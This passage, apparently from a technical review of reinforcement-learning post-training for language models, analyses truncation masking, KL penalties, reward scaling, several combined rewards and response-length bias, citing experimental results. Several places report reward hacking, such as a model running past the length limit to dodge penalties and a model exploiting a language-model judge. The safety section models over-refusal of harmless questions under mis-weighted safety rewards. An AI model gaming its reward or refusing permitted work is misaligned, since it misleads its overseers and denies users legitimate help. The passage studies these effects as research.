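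The formula predicts similar behavior in agents that use tools over many turns. Suppose success earns 1 and each turn subtracts 0.05. If finishing a task would take 12 more turns, continuing is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 60%. A bonus instead encourages longer episodes. If each well-formed tool call adds 0.05, an agent that makes one call per turn until a 40-turn limit collects 2.0, compared with 1.5 for one that succeeds in 10 turns.

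Centering per-turn rewards can introduce such a penalty by accident. If an agent receives a reward of 1 for success and usually succeeds in 10 turns, its average reward is 0.1 per turn. After subtracting 0.1 from each turn's reward, succeeding in 20 turns gives a return of −1, while giving up after one turn gives −0.1. An agent trained this way would learn to abandon any task that takes much longer than average.

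### Scoring responses that hit the length limit

Training code usually scores a response that hits the length limit as wrong, since it contains no final answer. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, treats this as noise in the reward, because sound reasoning can be penalized just for being long. The recipe's first change was to mask truncated responses (leave them out of the loss), which raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30 to 36.

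Truncated responses usually score 0. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected reward for a prompt is then f × a, where f is the probability that a response finishes within the length limit and a is the accuracy of the responses that finish. The policy can therefore increase its expected reward by finishing more often or by answering more accurately.

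He et al. trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8K tokens, which cut off about 40% of responses at the start of training. Overall training accuracy rose from the beginning, but for the first 100 steps this was entirely because the model finished more of its responses. The accuracy of finished responses fell sharply during those steps and began to improve only later.

They also compared two kinds of masking. Both give truncated responses an advantage of zero, but one still counts them in the group mean and the other leaves them out. Let f be the fraction of responses that finish and a the accuracy of those responses. For large groups, and ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the expected update from the finished responses is ∇(fa) − b∇f, where b is the group mean. If the mean includes truncated responses, b = fa, and if it leaves them out, b = a. The table gives the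 resulting weight on finishing more often, with an example where 60% of responses finish and half of those are correct. The weight on improving the accuracy of finished responses is f in every row.

| Treatment of truncated responses | Weight on finishing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scored −1, when a wrong answer scores 0 | a + 1 | 1.5 |
| Scored 0, the same as a wrong answer | a | 0.5 |
| Masked, but counted in the group mean | a(1 − f) | 0.2 |
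| Masked and left out of the group mean | 0 | 0 |

The first row has a drawback on hard prompts. Even if the model never finds the right answer (a = 0), it still has a full incentive to finish, which it can do with any quick guess. Scoring truncated and wrong answers equally avoids this.

He and colleagues' results follow the order of the other three rows. Truncation fell fastest without masking and more slowly when truncated responses were masked but still counted in the mean. When they were also left out of the mean, truncation rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell, although finished responses became more accurate. He and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking. The model may be learning to avoid the penalty for wrong answers by running past the limit. In a group with three correct, two wrong and three truncated responses, leaving the truncated ones out of the mean gives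 a wrong answer an advantage of −0.6 before division, while a truncated response gets 0.

After this stage, He and colleagues tested all three models on AIME 2024 with a limit of 32K tokens, which leaves room for nearly every response to finish. The models were equally accurate, but the one trained without masking used fewer tokens, so the researchers dropped masking. In a separate check, training with the 8K limit cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 without reducing accuracy. Responses grew longer again, and accuracy rose, once they raised the limit to 16K.

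### Why studies of masking disagree

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, tested masking at four successive limits while training another 7-billion-parameter model. Masking clearly helped at 8K tokens, where the limit initially cut off about 30% of responses. The benefit was smaller at 16K and almost gone at 24K, and at 32K masking made the model worse. The table gives scores after the 32K stage on two mathematics competitions and two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

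| Training at 32K | Test limit | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With masking | 32K | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Without masking | 32K | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| With masking | 64K | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Without masking | 64K | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

The differences on mathematics are small, given that sampling alone produces a standard deviation of 0.7 in an AIME 2024 score. They also shrink when the test allows 64K tokens, so the masked model probably did worse partly because it ran out of tokens. The gap on the newer programming benchmark does not shrink with the longer limit.

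The Qwen3 experiments on easy and hard data, discussed in the previous section, also tested masking with an 8-billion-parameter model. Masking helped substantially at a limit of 8K and much less at 20K. Inspection of the truncated responses suggested that masking mostly protects good reasoning when the limit is tight and endless repetition when it is generous. At 8K, the limit cut off many responses in the middle of productive reasoning, while at 20K more of the truncated responses were repetitive and would never have finished.

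The same researchers also found that, during training without masking, repetitive responses made up a growing share of the truncated ones, while masking kept the share low. They took this as a sign that masking helps the model learn when to stop. But without masking, the share could grow even if the number of repetitive responses did not. The penalty for truncation teaches the model to shorten the responses it is able to finish, so repetitive ones make up more of those that still reach the limit.

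The limit explains much, but not all, of the disagreement between studies. He and colleagues found no lasting benefit from masking at 8K, while Liu, Yang and colleagues did at the same limit. The two studies used different starting models, training data and batch sizes. He and colleagues also suggest that masking may have hurt their runs by leaving fewer responses in each batch to learn from. *DAPO* found a large benefit with a limit of at least 16K. Its model had not previously been trained on long reasoning, and its gain is the difference between two steps in a sequence of added techniques, so the benefit may not carry over to other recipes.

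*DAPO* also proposes a compromise between masking and a full penalty. A response of up to 16,384 tokens incurs no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty grows linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens, where the code cuts the response off. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. The penalty encourages brevity, but even a correct answer that only just fits earns 0, which is more than any wrong answer earns. Adding the penalty raised the AIME 2024 score from 38 to 41.

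### Truncation as a deliberate length penalty

If developers want shorter responses, the pressure to finish is useful, and masking would remove it. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of only 4,000 tokens and gave truncated responses a reward of 0. When they divided advantages by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, responses got shorter but accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. When they used the batch's standard deviation instead, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 points higher at a similar length.

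Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to variance. They report that the average variance of the advantages within a prompt, measured before training, rises from 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens to 0.40 with a limit of 4,000, and they argue that higher variance makes GRPO's advantages more biased. These figures are hard to interpret, because rewards of 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the variance is 1 in any group with mixed results and 0 in any other, so the average would only measure the share of prompts with mixed results. Their proof of bias also compares the advantage after this division with the advantage before it, so it would show a bias even if the code used the true standard deviation.

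The weighting of prompts may be a better explanation. With groups of 16, group-level division gives a lone correct response 3.9 times the weight of a correct response in a group where half the responses are correct, while a shared divisor gives it 1.9 times. Under a tight limit, the lone success on a hard prompt is often the only response short enough to finish, so group-level division gives extra reinforcement to exceptionally short reasoning. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the pattern of falling accuracy.

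Changing the divisor did not fully restore accuracy. At the start of training, all 16 responses to nearly half of the prompts earned 0, mostly because they ran over the length limit. Later, all 16 responses were correct for about 40% of prompts. Liu, Dong and colleagues replaced both kinds of prompt with new ones until each batch was full. With this step, responses first became shorter and then grew to use the available length, whereas without it they settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. The recipe also raised the upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in each update.

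The finished model averaged 2,405 tokens per response over five mathematics benchmarks, down from 7,747, and its accuracy was slightly higher on all five. On AIME 2024 it scored 55.6, compared with 55.4 before training. Further training with a limit of 2,000 tokens for questions the model already solved reliably shortened responses by another 10%, but the AIME score fell to 53.9. A stronger model with 8 billion parameters also dropped on AIME, from 66.4 to 63.5, even with a looser limit of 6,000 tokens. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute that loss to the quality of the public training data. They recovered the lost accuracy by merging part of the trained model's changes back into the original, which made responses somewhat longer.

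## Reward scale against the KL penalty and against other rewards

If the objective contains only one reward, multiplying it by a positive number changes only the size of the updates. But many objectives combine the reward with another term, such as a KL penalty or a second reward, and then the scale determines how much a gain in the reward counts against a loss on the other term.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

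The KL-penalized objective from the first section has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, rearrange the formula to give R = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z, and substitute that into the objective:

E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

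Z(x) does not depend on the policy being trained, and the last divergence is zero only when π equals π*.

Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the factor cancels. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that this holds even if the constant differs between prompts. Multiplying every reward by k does not cancel; it has the same effect as dividing β by k, because the formula contains the reward only as R/β.

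Suppose the reference policy gives a prompt's two possible responses equal probability.

| Rewards | β | Probability of the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 73% |
| −1 and +1 | 1 | 88% |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 88% |
| 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 99.995% |

The KL penalty estimate in GRPO's loss leads to a different optimum, as the first section explained, but that optimum has the same two invariances. With β = 1, the higher-reward response has a probability at the optimum of 71% when the rewards are 0 and 1, and 81% when they are −1 and +1.

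At β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by e²⁵, or about 70 billion. The optimal policy would almost always answer correctly, even if the reference policy did so only once in a million tries. The penalty still matters for whatever the reward doesn't score, because equally rewarded responses keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference. It also matters for small differences in graded rewards, because a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by only 1.28.

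### How standard-deviation division weakens the penalty

As the first section noted, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation σ rescales the reward but not the KL penalty. For one prompt, the expected update is therefore

(1/σ) ∇E[R] − β ∇KL = (1/σ) (∇E[R] − βσ ∇KL)

The penalty has a local strength of βσ relative to the original reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry for 0/1 rewards.

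The effect is milder in small groups. Groups with identical rewards produce no reward update, but the KL penalty still applies to them. Dividing β by the exact weights from the section on changed objectives gives the penalty's average strength relative to the reward.

| Success rate | Very large groups | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50β | 0.54β |
| 0.9 | 0.30β | 0.43β |
| 0.99 | 0.10β | 0.38β |

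Without the division, groups of eight give 1.14β at every success rate.

This changes where training settles. In the example with two equally likely responses, rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 1, the optimum gave the better response a probability of 73%. With division by the standard deviation and groups of eight, the reward and an exact KL gradient balance at about 91%. With very large groups, they never balance and the policy goes all the way to 100% unless β is above about 1.5, because the reward's pull grows faster than the penalty's as the better response approaches certainty.

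Graded rewards can weaken the penalty much more. Normally, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference when rewards barely differ, which limits the damage from an unreliable scorer. In the earlier example with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, dividing by the standard deviation cuts the penalty's local strength to 4% of β. The penalty is therefore weakest in the groups where the scorer's ranking is least reliable.

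The division is useful in practice because it cancels the scale of the reward. A developer who raises the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 10 points doesn't have to raise β tenfold to keep the same balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

### Normalizing the reward and penalty together

Yao and colleagues tried subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalizing, an apparently simple fix that makes the division affect both. They used mathematics problems and groups of five, and training collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they tested, which had 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters.

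They attribute the collapse to a distorted objective. In their analysis, GRPO's reward term follows the arcsine objective and the penalty should stay outside it. If the penalty goes into the reward, the division multiplies its gradient by a factor that varies between prompts. The divisor also changes, because the variance of the penalized reward is

p(1 − p) − 2β Cov(r, D) + β² Var(D)

where p is the success rate, r is the original reward and D is the response's total log-ratio to the reference.

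That distortion exists but probably doesn't explain a collapse. On any one prompt, the shared divisor keeps the reward and penalty in their original proportion, so in expectation they still balance at the policy given by the exponential formula above. The same paper also shows that, at the optimum, every response to a prompt has the same penalized reward. A likelier cause of collapse is that the spread within each group shrinks towards zero as training approaches that point, so dividing by it enlarges whatever differences remain.

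The same thing can happen early in training in any group where all the answers are correct. Suppose five correct responses have penalties of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. After division by the group's standard deviation, their advantages range from +1.41 to −1.41, as large as the gaps between right and wrong answers in other groups. Training then pushes the model strongly towards responses that happen to look more like the reference. PPO and RLOO, in the forms described earlier, avoid this problem because they don't divide by a group's standard deviation.

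Yao and colleagues instead normalize the original reward and then subtract a penalty from each token's advantage. This penalty is β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response, because an early token affects which tokens come later. A separate penalty on each token in the loss does not account for that effect.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

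| Model and test | No penalty | Penalty in the loss | Penalty added after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, MATH500 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 96.1 |
| 30B, AIME 2024 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| 4B, MATH500 | 86.2 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| 4B, AIME 2024 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 41.1 |

The new placement clearly performed best with the largest model, but the ordinary loss penalty did better on both AIME sets with the 4-billion-parameter model. The experiments are good evidence against normalizing the penalty together with the reward, but weaker evidence for any one alternative.

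### Setting the strength for each prompt

Since only R/β matters, a developer can also choose a different ratio for each prompt. Matrenok and colleagues do this to counter sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds easily and so reduces the range of problems it can solve with repeated attempts.

They start from an objective called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a success rate p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its slope is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. They prove that the best policy for pass@k with a KL penalty is the usual exponential formula with β replaced by

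β_eff(x) = β / (k(1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹)

where p* is the success rate that the best policy reaches on prompt x. With k = 4, the strength is 0.34β on a prompt where p* is 0.1 and 250β where it is 0.9. The penalty therefore holds the policy back on easy prompts and frees it on hard ones. GRPO's division, by contrast, treats the two alike.

To find p*, they sampled 30 responses per prompt from the reference policy, estimated its success rate and solved an equation. This took about half an hour, compared with 10 to 12 hours for a training run.

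Multiplying the prompt's rewards by k(1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹ and leaving β alone gives the same control. But for 0/1 rewards, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels this multiplier, as it cancels any other scale. Matrenok and colleagues suggest applying the multiplier after the division, dropping the division, or adjusting β in the penalty instead.

They trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters on MATH and tested them on AIME 2026. Training with k above 1 usually gained less on a single attempt but did better when the model had many attempts. These runs used methods that fit the exponential formula directly. Their GRPO version used graded programming rewards and no KL penalty. The transformation is nonlinear for graded rewards, so the division doesn't cancel it, and this version also did better with many attempts.

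### Summing or averaging the penalty over tokens

The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and the exponential formula applies to that sum. Some code averages the tokens' log-ratios instead, which gives β a quite different meaning.

Suppose β = 0.01 and the average log-ratio is 0.01 per token. The KL penalty summed over tokens is 0.05 for a 500-token response and 0.8 for an 8,000-token response. A penalty of 0.8 is most of the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. The penalty averaged over tokens is 0.0001 for both responses.

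If the KL penalty is part of the reward, summing it over tokens creates different incentives from averaging it. The sum favours stopping sooner when the policy has drifted from the reference. The average favours padding, because extending a 500-token response with 500 tokens on which the two policies agree halves the average. These are predictions from the formulas. A direct test would compare the two penalties with β set so that they are equal at the starting response length.

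GRPO's loss divides both the reward term and the KL penalty by the response's length, so the division doesn't change their relative weight within a response. The penalty on each token depends only on that token's divergence, so it doesn't accumulate over a long response.

*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) trains a small model to answer questions in several languages from English documents, with a larger teacher model as the reference for the KL penalty. The written objective is the reward minus β times the token-average divergence, but the code divides only the reward term by the group's standard deviation, so the balance between reward and penalty varies between prompts. The penalty still prevented falls of up to about 27 percentage points in how often the model answered in the right language.

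Another experiment by Yao and colleagues unintentionally involves a length incentive. GRPO's estimate of the KL penalty is never negative, so its sum over the remaining tokens can only count against a response. They tried to correct this by subtracting a baseline equal to the batch's average penalty per token times the number of tokens remaining. On the smallest model, this lowered the MATH500 score from 84.8 to 68.3, although the AIME 2025 score rose from 11.8 to 19.9.

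They suggest that the baseline was too coarse. It also fails the independence condition for baselines, because the number of remaining tokens depends on what the policy writes. Subtracting it from the penalty gives the policy a small bonus for each additional token, and this kind of per-step offset causes survival bias.

### Learned rewards and the decline of the penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the right β depends on the scale of the learned reward model. The usual reward model converts the gap between two responses' scores into a probability of preference, and a gap of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. If the two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring one 73% of the time with β = 1 and almost every time with β = 0.1. A more confident reward model with the same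 ranking has larger gaps, so a β tuned for one reward model may be too weak for another.

Many RLHF systems also clip rewards to a fixed range, which limits how far the reward can move the policy from the reference. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 1, the reward can raise one response's probability relative to another's by at most a factor of e², or about 7.4. Responses that score above the upper limit all get the same reward, so their probabilities relative to each other stay the same as in the reference.

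In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) cite Gao and colleagues (2023) for the view that a KL penalty slows training and may not improve performance. Many recipes with rule-based rewards now omit the penalty, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that omitting it risks reward hacking when the scorer is a reward model or another language model.

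One alternative is to keep the penalty but periodically reset the reference to the current policy, which relaxes the limit gradually. If each round reaches its optimum, the exponential formula applies once per round, so two rounds multiply the original probabilities by exp(2R/β). After n rounds, the policy is the same as after a single round with penalty strength β/n.

Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets help because they steer training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward and the reward model tends to be more accurate. They then replace the KL penalty with a direct penalty on the size of the gradient. This gave better results than a KL penalty in their RLHF experiments, and it stopped a model from exploiting a language-model judge on mathematics problems. Their theory assumes continuous actions, so the evidence for language models is mainly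 experimental.

### Several rewards in one sum

When training adds several rewards together, their relative scales act as weights. If tool-call correctness scores from −3 to 3 and format scores 0 or 1, correctness can change the total by up to six times as much as format can.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) concludes that GRPO's advantage favours whichever reward has the higher variance. Within a single group, the large component dominates the ranking because it dominates the sum of the rewards. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) attributes the largest reward's dominance to the shared divisor, but the divisor can't favour one component over another within a group because it divides the whole sum by one number.

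The shared divisor does change the balance between groups. Suppose each group has four responses, and each response gets a main reward of 0 or 1 plus a minor reward of 0 or 0.1. In one group, two responses earn the main reward, and the minor reward goes to one of those two and one of the other two. In another, all four responses have the same main reward and only one gets the minor reward. The table shows how much the minor reward raises a response's advantage over that of an otherwise identical response in the same group.

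| Method | Main reward varies | Main reward is constant |
|---|---|---|
| No division | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GRPO | 0.20 | 2.31 |
| GDPO, before its batch step | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Under GRPO, the minor reward counts nearly 12 times as much when every response in a group gets the same main reward. This happens in more groups as the model gets better at the main task, so the minor reward comes to dominate the updates.

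This isn't always harmful. It may explain why GRPO learned the output format in the tool-calling experiment described earlier, while the version without division never did. When all the calls in a group were equally good, division would have raised the format reward to full strength.

*GDPO* normalizes each reward separately within the group, multiplies each by its weight, adds them up and then normalizes across the batch. In the tool-calling experiment, accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher than with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 4.3 points higher. The paper mainly argues that GRPO's advantages don't reflect how many of the rewards a response earned. For example, if two responses are scored on two 0/1 rewards, GRPO gives them the same advantages whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, while GDPO's advantages are twice as large for 0 and 2.

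The paper also says that GDPO can learn from three responses whose rewards each total 1, where the responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. With equal weights it can't, because the two normalized rewards are negatives of each other and cancel.

Normalizing each reward separately changes the rewards' relative weights even within one group, so it can change the policy that training converges to on a single prompt. It also removes any weighting the designer built into the raw scales. A reward that ranges from −3 to 3 and one from 0 to 1 then count equally unless the designer adds explicit weights.

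Explicit weights don't always work as intended either. In another *GDPO* experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and halving its weight changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by less than one percentage point. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

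*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sum of the rewards but changes the divisor. GRPO divides by the square root of the sum of all the rewards' variances and covariances. In the paper's example with three rewards, the variance of one large reward makes up 91% of that total, although the other two rewards are strongly correlated with each other. CorrGRPO uses correlations instead, so each reward that varies contributes equally whatever its scale.

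CorrGRPO preserves the designer's weights and prevents one reward from taking over as it does in the table. But multiplying every reward by 10 makes every advantage 10 times larger, so the reward scale again changes the relative strength of a KL penalty.

### Safety scores and refusals

A refusal usually scores high on safety and low on helpfulness, so the relative scale of these two rewards can determine how often a model refuses. Take a harmless question that sounds risky. An answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.2 and 1.0. The reward is helpfulness plus w times safety, and the reference policy refuses 10% of the time. The exponential formula then gives these refusal rates:

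| Safety weight w | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 13% | 69% |
| 4 | 17% | 98% |

The two totals are equal at w = 2. With a strong KL penalty, a poor choice of w does limited damage, but with a weak one, the model goes from almost never refusing to almost always refusing as w passes 2. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this switch sharper. If a group contains only these two kinds of response, GRPO's advantages depend on which kind has the higher total, not on the size of the gap, so a weight of 2.1 pushes towards refusal as hard as a weight of 4.

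Hu and colleagues came close to measuring this trade-off. They trained agents with a reward of one point for completing the user's task and one for resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On a separate benchmark without attacks, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 64.75% of tasks before training, 30.00% after GRPO and 59.75% after CorrGRPO.

An agent that had become too cautious would show this pattern, but the benchmark measures task success, and an agent can fail a task without refusing it. GRPO also improved the 3-billion-parameter model's score on the same test and left the 8-billion-parameter model's score unchanged. Both rewards were 0 or 1, so a mismatch in their ranges can't explain the result. CorrGRPO's divisor is at least twice GRPO's here unless the two rewards are negatively correlated. The resulting smaller updates may have preserved more of the model's original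 ability.

The amount of safety data matters as well as the reward. *Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) mixed different amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples. More safety data raised refusals without reliably making the model safer, and general ability tended to fall. Adding safety prompts is similar to raising w for the whole dataset, since the objective is an average over prompts. But it also changes the data the model trains on, so these results are only indirect evidence about reward scale.

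Several methods avoid adding the two scores:

- **Separate prompts.** *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a safety reward for harmful prompts and a task-completion reward for harmless ones. This gave a better trade-off between safety and refusal than one preference reward for all prompts. The two rewards never compete within a group, so GRPO's normalization removes any difference in their scales.
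- **A safety veto.** In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a response with a safety score of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful response earns little. Multiplying the two scores has this effect.
- **The lowest score.** *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) applies a minimum to the safety, utility and honesty scores on harmless prompts, so a refusal can't make up for low utility with perfect safety. It also applies the KL penalty only on those prompts, to limit drift towards refusing them.
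- **A floor for answers.** *AlphaAlign* (2025) gives zero reward for refusing a harmless request. It adds a bonus for answers of above-average helpfulness but never a negative score for weaker ones, which could otherwise make a safe but mediocre answer worth less than a refusal.
- **A constraint.** Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that Hu and colleagues describe, maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. A multiplier on the harm score rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it is within it, so training finds the relative weight itself.

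These designs are less sensitive to scale, but some of them make offsets matter. Adding 1 to every safety score leaves a weighted sum's optimum unchanged. In a product, the same change removes the veto, because an unsafe response now scores 1 on safety and keeps its full helpfulness reward. In a minimum, safety then almost never determines the reward. Under a constraint, adding 1 to every harm score without moving the limit can rule out policies that were acceptable before.

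## Verbosity: when the sign of the advantage moves response length

Responses often get longer during reinforcement learning. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Many researchers took its growing responses as a sign of better reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues pointed to GRPO's division by response length as another possible cause, since it can make some responses longer whether or not the extra text helps.

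### Dividing by response length

Dividing by response length spreads a response's advantage over all of its tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.5, each token gets −0.005 in a 100-token answer and −0.0005 in a 1,000-token one. Likewise, each token in a correct answer gets a larger positive share when the answer is short. Training therefore favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

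Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that a longer response also has more token terms to add up, so the numerator grows with the divisor. It does, but the exact policy gradient already contains this sum, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Dividing by length therefore changes the weight of the whole response, as if the 1,000-token answer had a tenth of the advantage of the 100-token one.

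Suppose a policy has a separate score for each of three responses to a prompt. The table shows how one average update changes their probabilities, scaled so that the correct answer gains 1.

| Response | Chance | Advantage | Change without length division | Change with length division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 20% | +2.0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 40% | −0.5 | −0.50 | −1.89 |
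| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 40% | −0.5 | −0.50 | +0.89 |

The division shrinks the long wrong answer's penalty so much that the answer becomes more likely despite its negative advantage. It gains nearly half of the probability that the short wrong answer loses.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on MATH problems. Under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, responses grew as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains had slowed, while under Dr. GRPO the growth was limited. On five test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO substantially shortened wrong answers while maintaining accuracy. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, but that mainly changes how prompts are weighted relative to each other, so it is a less likely cause of the difference.

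"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" conjectures that the habit of dividing by length came from pretraining code. In pretraining, text is packed into fixed-length blocks, so the divisor is constant and does no harm.

*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes the same bias in a model that lists the objects in an image. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have a positive advantage, and the division amplified the push towards listing fewer objects.

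### Why the same bias can shorten responses

The effects on correct and wrong answers pull overall length in opposite directions. If correctness does not depend on length, and ignoring the standard deviation, the expected push on length for one prompt is

(α − β) p(1 − p) ∇E[1/length]

where p is the success rate and α and β are the weights that the update gives to correct and wrong answers. When the two weights are equal, the effects cancel. Extra weight on wrong answers makes responses longer, and extra weight on correct answers makes them shorter. Without the division, 1/length becomes a constant with a gradient of zero, so unequal weights no longer affect length on average.

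In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) call the length bias in GRPO "not very significant" because the contributions of correct and wrong answers are roughly balanced. They find a stronger effect in GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. In their runs, clipping removed a wrong response from the update once its average token probability had fallen by 0.2%, and a correct one once it had risen by 0.25%. They report that this removed more wrong responses than correct ones, which left correct answers with more weight.

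With all other settings equal, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model produced longer responses under GRPO and shorter ones under GSPO. Liu, Yin and colleagues then removed the length division by multiplying each response's loss by its length. They called this variant LUSPO and tested it on two text models.

| Model | GSPO tokens | LUSPO tokens | GSPO, AIME 2024 | LUSPO, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
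| Qwen2.5 7B | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7 | 83.6 |

Removing the division made responses longer here and shorter in the Dr. GRPO experiment. Both results are consistent with the formula, but neither study varied the balance between correct and wrong answers on its own, so the explanation remains untested.

Response length also depended on the training data. Under GSPO, the vision-language model's responses got shorter when it trained on a general science dataset and longer when the researchers added harder mathematics problems. If longer answers are correct more often, any method that maximizes reward should make the model's answers longer.

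### Averaging over tokens

*DAPO* also avoids dividing by each response's length. It divides the sum over all tokens by the total number of tokens in the group. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that correct and wrong answers then count in proportion to their average lengths, an effect it calls sign-length coupling. In a group with four correct answers of 500 tokens and four wrong ones of 1,000, the wrong answers get two thirds of the total weight.

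*EviRover* (2026) likewise argues that token averaging undoes the balance that group centering creates. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, attributes responses that grow while accuracy stays flat to token averaging. It recommends averaging within each response first, the step that Dr. GRPO removes.

The algebra favours Dr. GRPO on this point. For a single prompt, summing over correct and wrong responses separately gives

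Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇p over correct responses, and −∇p over wrong ones

because the two probabilities add up to 1. Raising correct answers and lowering wrong ones therefore have the same expected direction. If wrong answers as a class get more weight, the expected update gets larger but its direction doesn't change, just as when the baseline moves. Giving different weights to short and long answers within a class does change the direction, and that is what dividing by response length does.

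Token averaging can still make updates noisier. *EviRover* measures this with an effective sample size, which falls when a few responses dominate. By the usual formula, a group with seven responses of 500 tokens and one of 8,000 carries about as much information as two equally weighted responses. Shen and colleagues similarly describe Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but increasing gradient variance.

Huang and colleagues propose a compromise called balanced aggregation. It averages over the tokens of all correct answers and all wrong answers separately, then weights each average by its number of responses. Long wrong answers no longer receive a smaller penalty per token than short ones, and correct and wrong answers have equal total weight. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six mathematics and programming benchmarks at the end of training.

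| Model and training data | Average within responses | Average over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

Token averaging did worst with the smaller model, where wrong answers were longer than correct ones by a wider margin. It did relatively better with the larger model, whose response lengths varied more. Most of these performance differences are small enough that they could be due to the choice of seed.

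Huang and colleagues also found that the token-averaged loss drifted far above zero, and they take this to confirm the bias. But the loss in the group of eight above would be +0.33 only because the wrong answers are longer, so the drift shows that the lengths differ, not that training is going wrong.

### The PPO argument

Fatemi and colleagues give a separate argument for PPO. They assume that the reward r comes only at the last token and that the value function V barely changes from one token to the next. With T tokens and a setting λ below 1, the advantages then shrink with distance from the end, and their average is about

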